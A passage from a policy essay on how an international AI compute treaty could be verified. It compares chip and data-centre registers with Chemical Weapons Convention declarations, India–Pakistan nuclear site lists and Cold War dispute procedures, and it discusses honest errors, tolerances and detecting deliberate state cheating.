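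Suppose a factory in England uses 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink. A chemist can turn thiodiglycol into mustard gas in one step, so the Chemical Weapons Convention includes it in Schedule 2, the second of its three lists of chemicals. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry often makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The convention also covers large plants that make other organic (carbon-based) chemicals, because a government could convert some of these plants to make weapons.

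The convention's Verification Annex sets a yearly quantity above which a country must declare a site, and usually a higher quantity above which inspectors may visit it. The last column gives figures from the annual report of the OPCW (2025), which administers the convention.

| Group | Declare above | Inspect above | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams for most laboratories | Any declared site | 11 of 28 |
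| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times as much | 42 of 229 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 of 374 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 137 of 4,441 |

For thiodiglycol the limits are 1 tonne and 10 tonnes, so the ink factory is above both.

The company enters its figures in a secure online database run by the British national authority, an office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes the process. The authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year and sends Britain's declarations to the OPCW in The Hague. British law requires the company to provide this information and to admit international inspectors.

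The factory appears in two declarations for each year. The first is a forecast, which for Schedule 2 is due at least 60 days before the year begins. Britain sent its forecast for 2026 on 23 September 2025, about six weeks before the deadline. The second is a report on what happened, due within 90 days after the year ends, so the figures for 2026 must reach The Hague by 31 March 2027.

If the factory wins a large order in June and needs five tonnes more thiodiglycol than it forecast, Britain must declare the extra activity at least five days before it starts. The factory doesn't need the OPCW's permission. An AI agreement could work the same way. Companies would forecast their training for the coming year, and governments would send a short amendment whenever the plans grew. A company would then wait five days for an unexpected run, instead of 30 days or more under MIRI's web draft.

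Inspectors will eventually visit the factory. The OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice before inspecting a Schedule 2 site, and the inspection may last up to four days. Inspectors compare the factory's records and equipment with its declaration and check that nobody is diverting the declared chemical or making any Schedule 1 chemicals. They can also take samples, though they did so in only six of the 200 industrial inspections in 2024. The average Schedule 2 inspection that year took 18 inspector-days, or about four or five people for four days.

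At the 2024 rate, a Schedule 2 site would be inspected about every five and a half years on average, and a plant in the largest group, which makes other organic chemicals, every 32 years. The OPCW takes risk into account when it chooses Schedule 2 sites, so the interval varies between them. The number of inspections has also not fully recovered from the pandemic. The OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year from 2015 to 2019 and about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021.

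In all, 80 of the convention's 193 members had declared a total of 5,502 industrial facilities by the end of 2024.

### Plants that are not on the list

These routine inspections take place only at declared sites. If a second, undeclared factory used thiodiglycol, inspectors could visit the ink factory every week without learning that the other one existed.

A list of declarations reveals little about what is missing from it. In 1998, 14 British organisations declared work with Schedule 3 chemicals, and in 2025 none did. The organisations may have closed, moved abroad or switched to other chemicals, and there is no reason to suspect anything worse. But a foreign government that saw only the declarations could not tell whether the work had ended or the organisations had stopped reporting it.

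The convention provides two ways to check for activity missing from the list. Exporting and importing countries both declare their trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. If Germany reports selling 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol to Britain and no British company reports using it, the OPCW has a reason to ask where it went, although the two countries' figures often disagree for innocent reasons. Any member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place it suspects, whether declared or not, though none did in 2024.

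Both methods depend on information that the declaring country did not supply. A government that wants to hide a plant will leave it off every list it writes, so reading those lists more carefully will not reveal it.

### What India and Pakistan exchange each January

India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear sites without any inspection. In an agreement signed on 31 December 1988, each promised not to attack the other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January, each tells the other the latitude and longitude of its sites, so that both know which places the promise covers. Indian Defense News' *India, Pakistan Exchange List of Nuclear Installations* (2026) traces the agreement to Pakistani fears in the 1980s, when a huge Indian military exercise raised the possibility of a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Israel had carried out a similar strike in 1981, when it bombed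 an Iraqi reactor.

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 and afterwards suspended trade and most high-level contact. They still exchanged lists of their nuclear sites on 1 January 2026, for the 35th consecutive year. Pakistan's foreign ministry gave its list to a representative of the Indian High Commission in Islamabad while India did the same in New Delhi, according to the Iranian state broadcaster IRIB.

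An unverified list is useful here because the agreement protects only listed reactors, which gives each government a reason to include its sites. Once India has received a reactor's coordinates, it cannot plausibly claim that its air force mistook the reactor for a barracks. Indian planners who want to obey the agreement also know which buildings to avoid.

The lists don't help either country judge how large the other's nuclear programme is. Pakistan cannot tell from India's list whether India has another enrichment plant that it left off, giving up the agreement's protection to keep the plant secret. This matters less than it would under an arms limit, because the agreement does not restrict how many plants either country may have.

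The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reported comments by General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior military officer, about the fighting in 2025. He said that an Indian weapon sent to find radars may have come down on the Kirana Hills by accident after failing to find its target. The agreement bans actions aimed at damaging nuclear sites, so an accident probably would not violate it. But both lists are secret, so other countries don't know whether the Kirana Hills site was on Pakistan's list.

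An AI agreement could create the same incentive to list data centres by promising that nobody will sabotage or hack the listed ones. Without that promise, listing mainly subjects governments to inspections. MIRI's treaty could make the promise only to governments that comply, because it relies on the threat of disabling the chips of those that do not.

### A register of AI chips

In MIRI's paper, Scher and colleagues propose a register of every cluster with computing capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links, or work together on one job. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would go on the register if they were in the same building, even if they belonged to separate university departments.

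A cluster also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is what 16 H100s have. Eight chips with 192 gigabytes each would exceed this even if they were no faster than H100s. The memory limit is meant to stop developers from spreading a forbidden training run across many small clusters.

Negotiators would have to close a gap between two thresholds. The definition covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, while the rule on chips that may stay outside declared facilities covers only those below 16. A laboratory with exactly 16 H100s (two standard servers) is in neither group, and a rival looking for a pretext could exploit this.

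Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and submit the register to the treaty's technical body. They would then update it at least every 90 days. Each entry would give the cluster's location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

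Between updates, the draft also requires a government to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and to wait for the technical body to approve the move. Broken chips count as working until inspectors have certified their destruction. Otherwise a government could declare 5,000 chips broken and install them somewhere else.

The three lists compare as follows:

| | Chemical plants | India–Pakistan | MIRI's register |
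|---|---|---|---|
| What goes on it | Sites above a yearly quantity | Nuclear installations | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| What an entry holds | Location, chemicals, amounts and uses | Location | Location, chips, serial numbers and connections |
| Updates | Forecast and report each year | Each 1 January | At least every 90 days |
| Checks | Inspection of a sample | None | Continuous monitoring and inspection |

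The limit of 16 is very low. In a paper on six layers of verification, which comes mainly from the research organisation RAND, Baker and colleagues want declarations only from owners of thousands of high-end chips. They suggest governments might even set the limit at hundreds of thousands, because the largest developers already work on nearly that scale. Their register would be much shorter and governments could complete it sooner, but it would omit clusters big enough to break MIRI's training limit of 10^24 FLOP.

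The next table shows the difficulty. It is again based on the assumption that each H100-equivalent performs 400 trillion operations a second, and that it uses about 1.4 kilowatts of power, including its share of the cooling. The last column gives the judgement of Scher and colleagues.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | Easy |
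| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 4 weeks | Unclear |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 9 months | Starting to be difficult |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | Difficult |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take two years to break the limit, because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic. On either assumption, few people would try to break the limit with such a small cluster. The row for 1,000 chips is the most worrying. A secret site of that size could break the limit in a month, yet it uses no more electricity than many ordinary factories, and nobody knows how reliably intelligence agencies would find it.

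### How inspectors could look for missing sites

Suppose China submits a register of its data centres and the United States wants to know whether it is complete. American intelligence has already located 40 Chinese data centres independently, and all 40 are on the register. If China had left out a random 5% of its sites, the chance of all 40 appearing would be only about 13% (0.95^40), so the match looks reassuring.

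But a government with something to hide would leave off the site it thought nobody had found, rather than one chosen at random. The comparison is therefore useful mainly for catching careless omissions, or a cheat who has misjudged what the other side knows. The United States should at least not reveal its list of 40 sites until it has received the register.

Tracking the chips is more promising. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, checking where each one is and who owns it. They cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped almost four million data-centre chips in 2023.

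If a government had secretly diverted 10,000 of four million chips, inspectors could pick 1,200 serial numbers and ask to see those chips. They would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that the government could not produce. If it had diverted only 1,000, they would need to check about 12,000 chips to have the same chance.

The inspectors must choose which chips to check by taking serial numbers from the manufacturers' and sellers' records. If they chose from the government's own register, they would find every chip in its place, because the government would not have registered those it had diverted. The serial numbers must also be hard to forge, or the owner could show the inspectors a substitute chip.

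Some chips would be missing for innocent reasons. If owners had lost or wrongly recorded one chip in 200, a sample of 1,200 would include about six such chips and only three diverted ones, and inspectors would have to investigate all nine.

Chips sold before the agreement are harder to account for. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could confirm the location and owner of many of them, but buyers may have resold others several times or smuggled them across borders. A country with its own chip factories could also leave some of their output undeclared. MIRI's paper proposes putting inspectors in the factories and stopping production wherever they cannot monitor it.

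Baker and colleagues treat satellite pictures and visits to suspicious sites only as supplements to these methods, because a determined government could get around them. It could put a data centre underground, underwater or in a disguised building, or spread the chips among many small sites. But these precautions have drawbacks. For example, few companies have built underwater data centres, and a government that hired one would create more potential whistleblowers.

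Inspectors can use electricity records to spot a warehouse that uses far more power than its neighbours, but so many businesses use large amounts of electricity that inspectors could not account for all of it. Power meters are more useful inside a declared data centre, where inspectors can compare the readings with the work its owner has declared.

A government could also hide chips inside a declared site. The IAEA deals with the equivalent problem at nuclear plants by checking their designs and visiting during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes. Inspectors could do the same at new data centres. At existing ones, they would have to compare the finished building with its plans.

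These checks need to be about equally good, because a violator will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 90% of false claims about declared sites but only 20% of secret sites, a sensible violator would build a secret site and have an 80% chance of escaping. Spending more on inspecting declared data centres would not reduce that chance. A secret site may be most likely to be discovered through the people who build and run it, which is why Baker and colleagues give so much weight to whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

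Scher and colleagues point out that a government must also find its own country's chips before it can list them. It could require owners to report, examine sellers' records and interview technicians who build data centres. Even if everyone were honest, the first register would almost certainly be incomplete. A government that did all this in 120 days would probably still miss some clusters near the limit of 16.

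### What a register would give away

A complete register would show a rival how much computing power a country has and where to bomb it. Baker and colleagues suggest that deterrence and physical protection could reduce the risk of an attack. They also point out that Washington and Moscow have exchanged the locations of their nuclear bases, including site diagrams under the 1991 START treaty.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because both countries also had missile submarines at sea. The other side could not easily find these, so knowing where a country's bases were was not enough to disarm it. Data centres stay in one place, and an attacker with the full register could in principle destroy or disable most of a country's computing power at once.

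MIRI's proposed treaty would concentrate chips in fewer places, partly so that other countries could disable them more easily if their owner tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect this threat to deter cheating. A government that distrusted its rivals might conclude that it was being asked to make its own data centres easier to attack.

Listing the largest sites would reveal little, because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. A register would reveal more about small and medium-sized sites, including any that a country's armed forces use.

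The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers have got around the restrictions. If China declared the serial numbers of smuggled chips, American officials could trace the first buyers and close the smuggling routes. China would therefore have a reason to leave those chips out even if it planned no forbidden training. An agreement might need an amnesty for chips acquired before it was signed, which the United States would find hard to accept.

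### Coe and Vaynman's argument

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this conflict explains why countries so rarely agree to limit their weapons, although an arms race costs all of them money. To trust an agreement, each side needs enough information to detect cheating, but the same information may help it attack or threaten the other. If detecting cheating requires more information than a country can safely reveal, the two sides cannot reach an agreement that both accept.

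Suppose the United States would trust an AI agreement only if inspectors could search 50 Chinese military bases a year for hidden chips, and China believes that more than 20 searches would expose its defences. No number of searches would be acceptable to both governments, so they would fail to agree even if both sincerely wanted the agreement and intended to obey it.

Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three cases: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In Iraq, the security services that hid evidence of weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his protection. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings.

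The argument applies most strongly to the search for undeclared sites. A government can show inspectors around a commercial data centre without revealing much about its armed forces. But a hidden cluster could be anywhere, so inspectors would need access to everywhere to rule one out by searching. Keeping track of chips may ease the conflict, since inspectors who can account for nearly every chip have less reason to search military bases.

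It would not remove the conflict altogether. Because armed forces also use AI chips, some serial numbers in the sample would belong to chips in secret buildings. The owner might have to bring those chips out for inspection, which would interrupt their use, or ask the inspectors to accept less evidence.

### Staged, sealed and aggregated lists

Governments could list their largest data centres first. Scher and colleagues suggest listing sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those above 10,000 in the following 30, and smaller ones after that. Rivals have probably found the largest sites already, so a government reveals little while it learns whether the other side is honest. But a government that cheats gets extra time to move chips into sites that are not yet due for listing.

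The United States and China could also start before any limit on training exists, with the confidential annual reports that Scher and colleagues include in their hypothetical second stage. Other countries would volunteer only the number of large data centres they have at that stage.

A sealed list would let a government commit to its entries without showing them. The government would add a long random number to each site's entry, calculate a separate hash for each, and hand over only the hashes. The random numbers would prevent a rival from finding the sites by trying every address in the country. If the rival later asked about a particular building, the government would reveal that entry, and the rival could confirm that it had been on the list from the beginning.

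A sealed list would work well for an honest government facing a false accusation. It would be less useful to a rival that did not know which building to ask about, because it can be as incomplete as an open list. The rival could also learn the whole list by asking about one building after another, so the two sides would need to limit the number of questions.

The OPCW already keeps some declarations confidential, with mixed success. One country that declared chemical weapons asked not to be named, and the OPCW's annual report still refers to it only as "a State Party". Outsiders have long believed that the country is South Korea.

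An aggregated list gives totals without naming sites. Britain does this for companies that handle small amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. In 2025, 253 organisations supplied figures, and the national authority added them together before sending them to the OPCW. A country could similarly declare its total number of AI chips, and a rival could compare that number with sales and import records without receiving any site addresses.

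But even a small error in the sales records would matter. If a country declared two million H100-equivalents and the records were accurate only to within 5%, the rival could not rule out another 100,000, which would be enough to exceed MIRI's training limit within a day.

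## Honest errors in declarations and how they are settled

When countries declare their trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the exporter's and importer's figures usually don't match. For 2023, 807 transfers were above the reporting threshold, and the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of them, or 70%, involving 89 countries. For 2022, it found discrepancies in 592 of 835, or 71%.

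The OPCW's yearly reports do not break these discrepancies down by cause or count how many the countries have since resolved. Several innocent causes are likely. A cargo that leaves Rotterdam in December may reach Mumbai in January, so the two governments count it in different years. A trader may send a cargo through a third country, so the exporter names the port and the importer names the factory. One government may leave out a weak mixture that the other includes, or may not know that the cargo arrived.

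It is hard to believe that 89 countries are diverting chemicals to make weapons. If nearly all the discrepancies are innocent, a rival learns very little from finding one. Suppose the rival thought there was a 2% chance that an importer was cheating, that cheating always produced a discrepancy, and that honest importers had one 70% of the time. A discrepancy would raise the chance of cheating only to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.70), or about 2.8%.

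Records of Schedule 1 chemical transfers agree much better. In 2023, the sending and receiving countries both declared 28 of the 29 transfers, and only the receiving country declared the other one. There are few such transfers, and both governments have to notify the OPCW of each one individually. An AI agreement could treat large shipments of chips the same way, with both governments reporting the serial numbers before the chips leave.

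Inspectors also find many faults in what countries declare about their factories:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial inspections | 196 | 200 |
| "Uncertainties" recorded | 0 | 0 |
| Issues needing further attention | 10 | 11 |
| Inspections after which the declaration needed more information | 116 | 108 |
| Visits to plants that declaration errors had wrongly made subject to inspection | 2 | 3 |

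More than half of the inspections led to a request for a fuller declaration, but inspectors did not record an "uncertainty" (the OPCW's term for an unresolved doubt about compliance) in either year.

### Late declarations

Many countries are also late with their reports on the past year. For 2023, 68 of the 88 countries with something to declare (77%) met the 90-day deadline, according to the January edition of the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). For 2024, 69 of 90 met it (also 77%), according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). For 2025, 66 countries met the deadline, but the final share depends on how many reported later.

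The share of declaring countries that reported on time always falls as late declarations arrive. Two months after the 2024 deadline it was 83%, or 69 of 83, according to the June edition of the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). It fell to 77% after seven more countries reported, the last of them Kuwait, almost a year late. Even 77% overstates punctuality, because the OPCW counts a country as on time if any part of its declaration arrives by the deadline.

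Most reasons for lateness are probably mundane. Belgium missed the 2024 deadline by one day. Some countries still send classified declarations by diplomatic pouch, which can cause delays, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). Eight countries were late with their reports for 2018, and 28 were late with their reports for 2019, which fell due at the start of the pandemic.

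Late filing is also a poor sign of a violation, because a government with something to hide has good reason to file on time. Russia filed its 2024 declaration almost three weeks early, although the United States has accused it of using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

Forecasts of the coming year's activities are more often on time. Of the 41 countries that filed forecasts for 2025, 39 sent at least part of them on time. These are mostly countries with established chemical industries, whose officials may have more practice. The United States and China would probably be more like these countries than like the membership as a whole.

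Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country with nothing to declare for the year does not have to say so. When eight countries that had declared activities for 2023 sent nothing for 2024, the OPCW had to ask whether the activities had ended. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by requiring a "nothing to declare" form. The form would take minutes to fill in, and a missing one would mean that the country had either overlooked it or refused to send it.

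### Eight errors in 400 entries

Errors would be just as routine in a register of data centres. An official might mistype a serial number, give the address of the building next door, or miss a delivery of replacement chips. If a country has 400 entries on its register and each has a 2% chance of containing a mistake, it should expect eight errors. If the errors are independent, there will be between 3 and 13 about 95% of the time. The chance of a perfect register is 0.98^400, or about 0.03%, so a rival should be more surprised to see no mistakes than to see ten.

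Even if officials were careful enough to get only 0.1% of entries wrong, there would still be a 33% chance of at least one mistake. Each quarterly update in MIRI's treaty could also introduce new mistakes. If the treaty treated every mistake as a violation, nearly every country with many data centres would be in violation from the first register onwards.

### A training run near the limit

An inspector can check a building's entry in the register against the building itself. The size of a training run is harder to settle because it depends on an estimate.

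Manufacturers publish the peak speed of their chips, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. A company that trains a model for 28 days on 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, could perform at most 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation the run uses 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 45% it uses 1.09 × 10^24. If the limit is 10^24, as in MIRI's treaty, the run is lawful at 40% and a violation at 45%, even if everybody agrees about the number of chips and the dates.

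The company can measure its own utilisation, but a rival watching from outside has to estimate it and could easily be off by five percentage points or more.

A company may honestly calculate two different totals for the computation used in one training run. Suppose its chips performed 1.02 × 10^24 operations, but 5% of those operations repeated work lost in crashes. If the company instead calculates the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data, it gets about 9.7 × 10^23, because that method leaves out the repeated work.

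It can also be unclear whether a failed run counts toward the limit. If the engineers abandon a first attempt after ten days, it has used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding that to a successful second attempt of 9.7 × 10^23 gives 1.3 × 10^24, well over the limit. The company could fairly object that nothing from the first attempt survives in the finished model. Its rival could reply that the engineers learned from the failure, or that the company still has the "failed" model.

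Later training can also make an accurate declaration out of date. If the company uses another 5 × 10^22 FLOP six months later to adapt the model for a new customer, the total rises to 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP. That breaks the limit only if the treaty adds the two stages together.

Negotiators could remove most of these disputes by counting every operation the chips perform for a project, including repeated steps and failed attempts, and setting the limit somewhat higher to allow for this waste. Inspectors could check that total more easily because they would not have to decide which operations had contributed to the finished model.

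### What a company never told its government

A government can also make a false declaration in good faith. A cloud company may rent chips to a customer who describes a training run as weather forecasting. A manufacturer may buy a smaller firm without noticing that the firm's research department owns a computing cluster. The government copies what the companies report, so its official declaration to the rival repeats their errors.

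If a declaration is wrong because a company misreported to its government, the government should only have to correct it upon learning the truth, provided it has a reporting law and enforces it. The company faces penalties at home. A rival could then ask for evidence of what the government knew and when, such as the company's original filing.

### The 150-kiloton understanding

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with estimates in the 1970s. Their 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but weapon designers could not predict exactly how powerful a new device would be. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Such a breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

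The understanding kept the limit at 150 kilotons and changed only the consequences of a small mistake. This is better than raising the limit to 165, because designers would then aim for 165 and sometimes exceed that too. The understanding's weak point was the word "slight", which the two sides did not define with a number.

AI developers need less room for accidents than bomb designers did. Nobody can stop a nuclear explosion halfway through, whereas a company can count operations as it trains and stop at 9.5 × 10^23. An AI agreement would need tolerance mainly for differences between the two sides' measurements.

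Those differences caused trouble under the test limit. Neither country had ratified the treaty, but both had said they would respect the limit. In 1984 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were likely violations. American analysts had estimated the size of Soviet explosions from the strength of the tremors, relying heavily on experience from Nevada. The rock under Nevada weakens tremors more than the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan does, and the analysts had not corrected enough for the difference, so their estimates were too high.

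The US government lowered its estimates in 1986. Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. In 1988 scientists from each country also measured an explosion at the other's test site, which gave both sides a known case to check their methods against.

A rival that assumed 45% utilisation for every foreign training run would make the same kind of mistake and conclude that many lawful runs were too large. The two sides could prevent this by measuring a few runs together at the start, on the types of chip and model that each commonly uses.

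### Time to correct mistakes

A correction period lets a government fix its own mistakes without penalty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for old weapons, which builders and farmers still dig up. Countries have 180 days to declare a new find, according to the UK Government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. This period starts at discovery because the country could not have declared the weapons sooner.

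An AI treaty might give governments 30 days to correct each register after submitting it. If a second team of officials checked the entries in that time and caught three-quarters of the mistakes, the error rate would fall from 2% to 0.5%. In a register of 400 entries, the expected number of errors would fall from eight to two, and the chance of having no errors would rise from 0.03% to about 13%.

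A cheat would try to use the same rule by pretending to discover a hidden cluster just before inspectors arrived. The protection should therefore end once another party has asked about the site or an inspector has given notice of a visit. The agency should also keep the original entry next to the corrected one, both dated, so that nobody can quietly rewrite the record.

Repeated corrections can indicate a problem more serious than clerical error. Syria has amended its original declaration of chemical weapons 20 times, according to the OPCW, and the additions include a production plant and four research facilities. An AI treaty could allow small corrections automatically but require an explanation for any that added a site above a certain size.

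Governments can also warn that their declarations will be late. The OPCW asks members to do so as early as possible, but few do. In 2024, 21 countries with activities to declare missed the deadline, and only Denmark had warned the OPCW beforehand. Three countries gave warning the following year. An agreement could encourage warnings by granting a short extension to any government that asks before the deadline, but not after it.

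### Asking in private first

Some discrepancies will remain after the correction period, and the rival then has to ask about them. The best-known forum for such questions was the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972 under their treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. It also covered their agreement limiting missile launchers. Delegations met at least twice a year, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

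In 1973 the United States noticed the Soviets digging what looked like extra missile silos, which would have been a violation. It raised the matter in the commission, and the Soviets replied that the holes were for launch control centres. The United States kept asking questions and collecting intelligence, and by early 1977 it was satisfied that the explanation was true. Lawful construction had been under suspicion for more than three years without causing a public crisis.

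American crews covered Minuteman silos with shelters while working on them, and the Soviets also complained that these shelters hid the silos from satellites. The United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

In another case, in early 1976, the Soviet Union fell behind on dismantling old missile launchers it had to remove as new submarines went to sea. Its delegation admitted this before the Americans raised it, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed that no more of the new submarines would begin sea trials until then. The delay was a breach, but the admission and the temporary halt made it much less worrying.

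Private talks helped less when one side was lying. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviets insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty. A private forum therefore needs deadlines. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country asked about its compliance has ten days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the country that asked can take the question to the convention's Executive Council.

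Ten days should be enough for the 1,000-chip run, since the company could export its utilisation records in an afternoon. Establishing who owned a batch of chips five years ago might take longer.

A duty to ask privately would also make pretextual accusations harder to sustain. Third countries could ask an accuser whether it had used the procedure and what answer it had received. The agency could confirm the dates of the question and the reply without revealing their content. An accuser that had skipped the procedure, or had gone public before the ten-day reply period ended, would be expected to explain why. A determined accuser could still ask the question, wait ten days and call any answer inadequate.

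### Inspection as the last step

Inspections cost more than letters, interrupt work and expose secrets, so they should normally come after the two sides have failed to settle a matter in writing. For the 1,000-chip run, inspectors would read the company's logs and then time a few hundred training steps on the same chips with the same code. If they measured 43% utilisation, the run would have used 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4% more than the limit. Under a rule like the 150-kiloton understanding, this could count as the country's first slight breach of the year. The two governments would record it and discuss how the company should measure its next run.

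Requiring written questions before every inspection would be a mistake when evidence can disappear. A government that had hidden 5,000 chips in a warehouse could move them during ten days of correspondence. The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages members to seek clarification first but lets them request a challenge inspection without doing so. An AI agreement could allow immediate inspection when a member suspected an undeclared site, but require a written question first when the doubt was about a number in a declaration.

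### Detecting cheats who use the tolerance

If an agreement forgives small errors, a developer can cheat by making small errors on purpose. A developer that knows a 4% breach will be treated as minor may plan every run to be 4% too large.

One way to tell honest errors from deliberate ones is to look at their direction. If the mistakes are honest, some governments should declare too many chips and others too few. If each of eight errors in a register were equally likely to go either way, the chance that all eight understated the number of chips would be 1 in 256, or 0.4%, so finding eight understatements would be a good reason to ask questions.

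A single register whose errors all point in the suspicious direction would not be enough for an accusation. If ten honest countries each filed four registers a year, with eight errors in each and every error equally likely to go either way, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one of the 40 registers had all its errors in the suspicious direction. The pattern would not mean much unless the same country repeated it.

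Honest errors may also lean toward understatement, because officials can easily forget a cluster but will seldom invent one. If 80% of honest errors are understatements, the chance that all eight are understatements rises from 0.4% to about 17%. The OPCW's visits to plants that were not subject to inspection show that over-declaration does happen, but nobody knows what share of honest errors about data centres would be understatements. The parties would have to learn it from a trial period or by comparing countries.

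The size of the errors gives more information than their direction. Suppose honest estimates of a training run are off by 10% in a typical case (one standard deviation), and a cheat regularly understates its runs by a further 5%. No single run would give it away. But random errors tend to cancel out in an average, while a regular understatement does not. To make the understatement three times as large as the remaining random error in the average, inspectors need to check (3 × 10 / 5)², or 36, runs:

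| Regular understatement | Runs to check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 36 |
| 2% | 225 |

An honest country would show an average understatement that large only about once in 740 times. Inspectors could take years to detect a 2% understatement, but a cheating country would gain only 2% more computation on each run, which would make little difference to its models.

This method assumes that the inspectors' own measurements have no systematic bias. American estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields did have one, so averaging more tests would only have made the analysts more confident in the wrong answer.

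A lasting difference in one direction can also be harmless. China and Japan both count the chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China, and China's total was higher in both 2023 and 2024. At the end of 2023 the totals differed by 221 items, according to the OPCW. A year later China had declared 153,677 items and Japan 153,665, a difference of 12. The two countries meet with the OPCW twice a year and have continued to destroy the weapons together.

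An agreement should allow much less room for sites missing from a declaration than for slightly wrong numbers. If a country has two million H100-equivalents, a 2% allowance covers 40,000 of them, which together could exceed the 10^24 limit in about 17 hours. The agreement could allow a wrong serial number at any site but require an immediate explanation for any missing site with more than, say, 1,000 chips.

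A cheating country that knew about these tests would add harmless errors in the other direction. It might overstate seven small clusters by ten chips each and leave out 5,000 chips at an eighth site. Someone who counted only the direction of the errors would see seven overstatements and one understatement, which looks innocent. Adding up the chips would show that the country had 4,930 more than it had declared.

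## When gaps in a declaration become the accusation

Inspectors ask for fuller declarations after more than half of their visits to chemical plants, and governments seldom make an issue of it. But in four disputes, an accuser treated gaps in a country's declarations as signs of an illegal weapons programme. North Korea in 1992 and Syria after 2013 were concealing things. Iraq in 2002 no longer had the weapons that the United States said it was hiding, and Russia has produced no convincing public evidence for its 2022 accusation about laboratories in Ukraine.

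### Iraq and resolution 1441

On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council voted 15–0 to give Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. The resolution, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002), gave Iraq 30 days to declare every aspect of its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, including civilian work. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, had warned in October that a country with a fairly large chemical industry might find this difficult in a short time (quoted in ZNetwork's *Misreporting Iraq's Weapons Declaration*). By comparison, MIRI's draft AI treaty gives governments 120 days to list their chips.

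Under paragraph 4 of the resolution, false statements or omissions in the declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply" with the resolution would be a further material breach, which the Council would assess. A material breach is a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend or end an agreement. Here the agreement was the ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War, so in Washington's view a breach could justify a new war.

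It was unclear whether an omission alone would put Iraq in further breach. In the U.S. Justice Department's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), government lawyer John Yoo argued that it would, because "and" in paragraph 4 meant "or". Otherwise, he wrote, Iraq could submit an honest declaration, shut out the inspectors and still not be in further breach. He also cited a United Nations press release that summarised the paragraph as covering "any false statement or omission".

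Yoo's argument is a good reason to treat a refusal of inspections as a breach, but a weaker reason to treat an omission as one, because a government can leave something out by mistake but can hardly shut out inspectors that way. The resolution also dealt with obstruction separately, in paragraph 11, which required the inspectors to report any interference to the Council. The press release only summarized the text the Council had voted on.

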